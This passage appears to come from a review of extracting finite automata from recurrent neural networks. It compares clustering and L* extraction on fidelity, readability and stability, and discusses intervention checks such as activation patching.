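| States after the second round | – | 7 |
| Rounds until deterministic | 3 | 12 |
| States in the final automaton | 6 | 190 |

The six-state automaton treated all nouns alike and made no ungrammatical predictions on the 5,400 sentences. The network had therefore learned to respond to a noun's position rather than to whether it was male or female, although the training sentences linked the two.

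The automaton with 190 states was too large to read, but the smaller, nondeterministic ones from earlier rounds were useful. The three-state version showed that the second network often predicted another noun straight after a noun, which is never grammatical. The average prediction error after nouns did not reveal this mistake because it differed only slightly between the two networks.

The seven-state version suggested why the second network failed at the end of the test sentences. To predict the end after the last verb, the network usually had to be in one particular state just before that verb, and only female nouns led to that state. The test sentences had a male noun at that point. If this explanation is right, replacing only the last noun with a female one, as in "boys like girls that women see", should often restore the correct answer, which Frank and Jacobsson could have checked.

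The six-state automaton explains less than its perfect record suggests. All the recorded sentences had the same seven-word pattern, so position in the sentence was enough to make a grammatical prediction. The automaton has essentially one state for each position, except that the two points where the sentence could end share a state. An automaton extracted from more varied sentences might have been much larger. The result shows that the network generalised to nouns in new roles, but not how it handled deeper embedding.

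The earlier study by Jacobsson and colleagues of a network with 1,000 recurrent units shows how fidelity and readability conflict. The five-state automaton from the first round revealed that the network had a simple strategy for unfamiliar sentences, nearly always predicting "that" after a noun. But it also implied that the network would occasionally predict the end of the sentence too early after "woman", which the network never did. The next automaton had seven states and distinguished singular from plural subjects. The program needed 38 rounds to reach a deterministic automaton, and the later automata reproduced the network's behaviour better but were very hard to read.

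Jacobsson and colleagues suggest choosing an extraction round based on whether fidelity or comprehensibility matters more. This is reasonable if the researcher also reports how often the chosen automaton disagrees with the network. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell which features of a small automaton belong to the network and which result from stopping the extraction early.

### Whether extraction gives consistent results

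An explanation is more convincing if a slightly different procedure also produces it. In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, the number of clusters (K), and the network's initial state vector. Larger networks took fewer epochs to learn, and for language 3, networks with more than ten hidden units gave the correct automaton over a wider range of K. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger networks separate their states more clearly.

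With fewer than eight clusters, accuracy was generally poor and varied widely, except on languages 1 and 2. Part of this was unavoidable. The automaton that fitted the training data for language 7 had seven states, so four of the 13 cluster counts (K) that Wang and colleagues tried, those from 3 to 6, were too small to produce it. For language 3, three of the 13 were too small. The average success rate of 75% therefore understates how reliable extraction was once K was large enough.

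Some of the consistency came from the extraction procedure. Like Schellhammer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues kept only the most frequent transition when several conflicted. This hides rare deviations that differ from network to network.

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They trained about 3,600 networks on Tomita's seven languages and four Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of two, three, six or eight kinds and are not regular. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and networks with a simplified multiplicative design. They trained ten networks for each configuration, each from a different random start.

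They extracted automata from every network both by clustering and by L*, the query method that Weiss and colleagues had adapted. For clustering, they made five automata with increasing numbers of states and kept the one that did best on a separate set of labelled strings. They measured stability as the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten networks, so a method counted as stable if its accuracy varied little between networks.

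For fully trained networks on the Tomita languages, L* and clustering were about equally accurate, but their automata differed greatly in size. On language 5, which needs four states, L* produced automata with more than 200 states from some LSTM, GRU and second-order networks, whereas clustering usually produced automata with fewer than ten states.

Dave and colleagues also stopped training some networks early, when their accuracy on the validation strings passed 85%, and none exceeded 90%. When applied to the LSTM and GRU networks, L* failed to produce valid automata for languages 3 and 7, and its results for languages 5 and 6 varied widely. Clustering gave more consistent automata, especially from second-order networks. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method when a network is imperfect.

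That conclusion holds for recovering the grammar, but not necessarily for explaining the network. An automaton that perfectly matched a network with 88% accuracy would also be 88% accurate, and it might need many states to reproduce the network's errors. Some of the large automata from L* may therefore have described their networks better than the small ones from clustering did. Dave and colleagues chose each clustered automaton by its accuracy on the true language, which favoured automata that left out the network's errors.

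The Dyck results are stronger evidence against L*. LSTM and GRU networks came close to 100% accuracy on these languages, but some of the automata that L* extracted from them scored below 50%. An automaton that is wrong about half the strings must disagree with a nearly perfect network on almost half of them, so low accuracy does imply low fidelity in these cases.

The same experiments show that an extracted automaton's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its network. GRU networks were the most accurate on the Dyck languages, but clustering extracted more accurate automata from second-order networks than from GRU networks. Since no finite automaton recognises a Dyck language, this may mean only that the second-order networks behaved more like finite automata.

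### Checks by intervention

The early experimenters usually knew the correct automaton and had unlimited test strings. An extracted automaton was also a complete explanation, in the sense that anyone could run it on a new string and compare its output with the network's. Present-day interpretability researchers try to explain much larger networks, usually without knowing the right answer in advance, and few explanations of large language models can be tested so directly.

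The early work mostly lacked intervention, which means changing something inside the network and observing the effect. Wiles and Elman were an exception, since they changed the weights of a counting network by hand. Researchers today often use activation patching, in which they run a model on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

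Replacing a simple recurrent network's complete state vector with one produced by another string is equivalent to running the network on more strings. The state vector is the network's only memory, so after the swap the network processes any continuation exactly as it would after that other string.

An experimenter could learn more by changing the state only partly, for example by moving the state vector to the centre of its cluster after every symbol. If only the automaton's states matter, the network should still give the same answers. Zeng and colleagues came close to this test when they rounded a trained network's activations and found that it lost accuracy. But they rounded to fixed values rather than to the centres of the network's clusters, so the loss does not prove that differences within a cluster mattered.

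Interventions can also show that an explanation gets the mechanism wrong even when it predicts every answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied transformers that had learned to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. A finite automaton can do this by treating the current order as its state and updating it after each swap. Using activation patching and other methods, Li, Guo and Andreas found that the transformers combined neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements over successive layers, rather than working through the swaps one at a time. Some also used a shortcut based on whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

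An automaton extracted from such a transformer could give the same answer as the transformer on every test string and still misrepresent how the transformer computed it. Recurrent networks suit this kind of explanation better because they update a single state after each symbol. When a recurrent network behaves as a finite automaton in Casey's sense, the automaton describes the network's computation as well as its answers.
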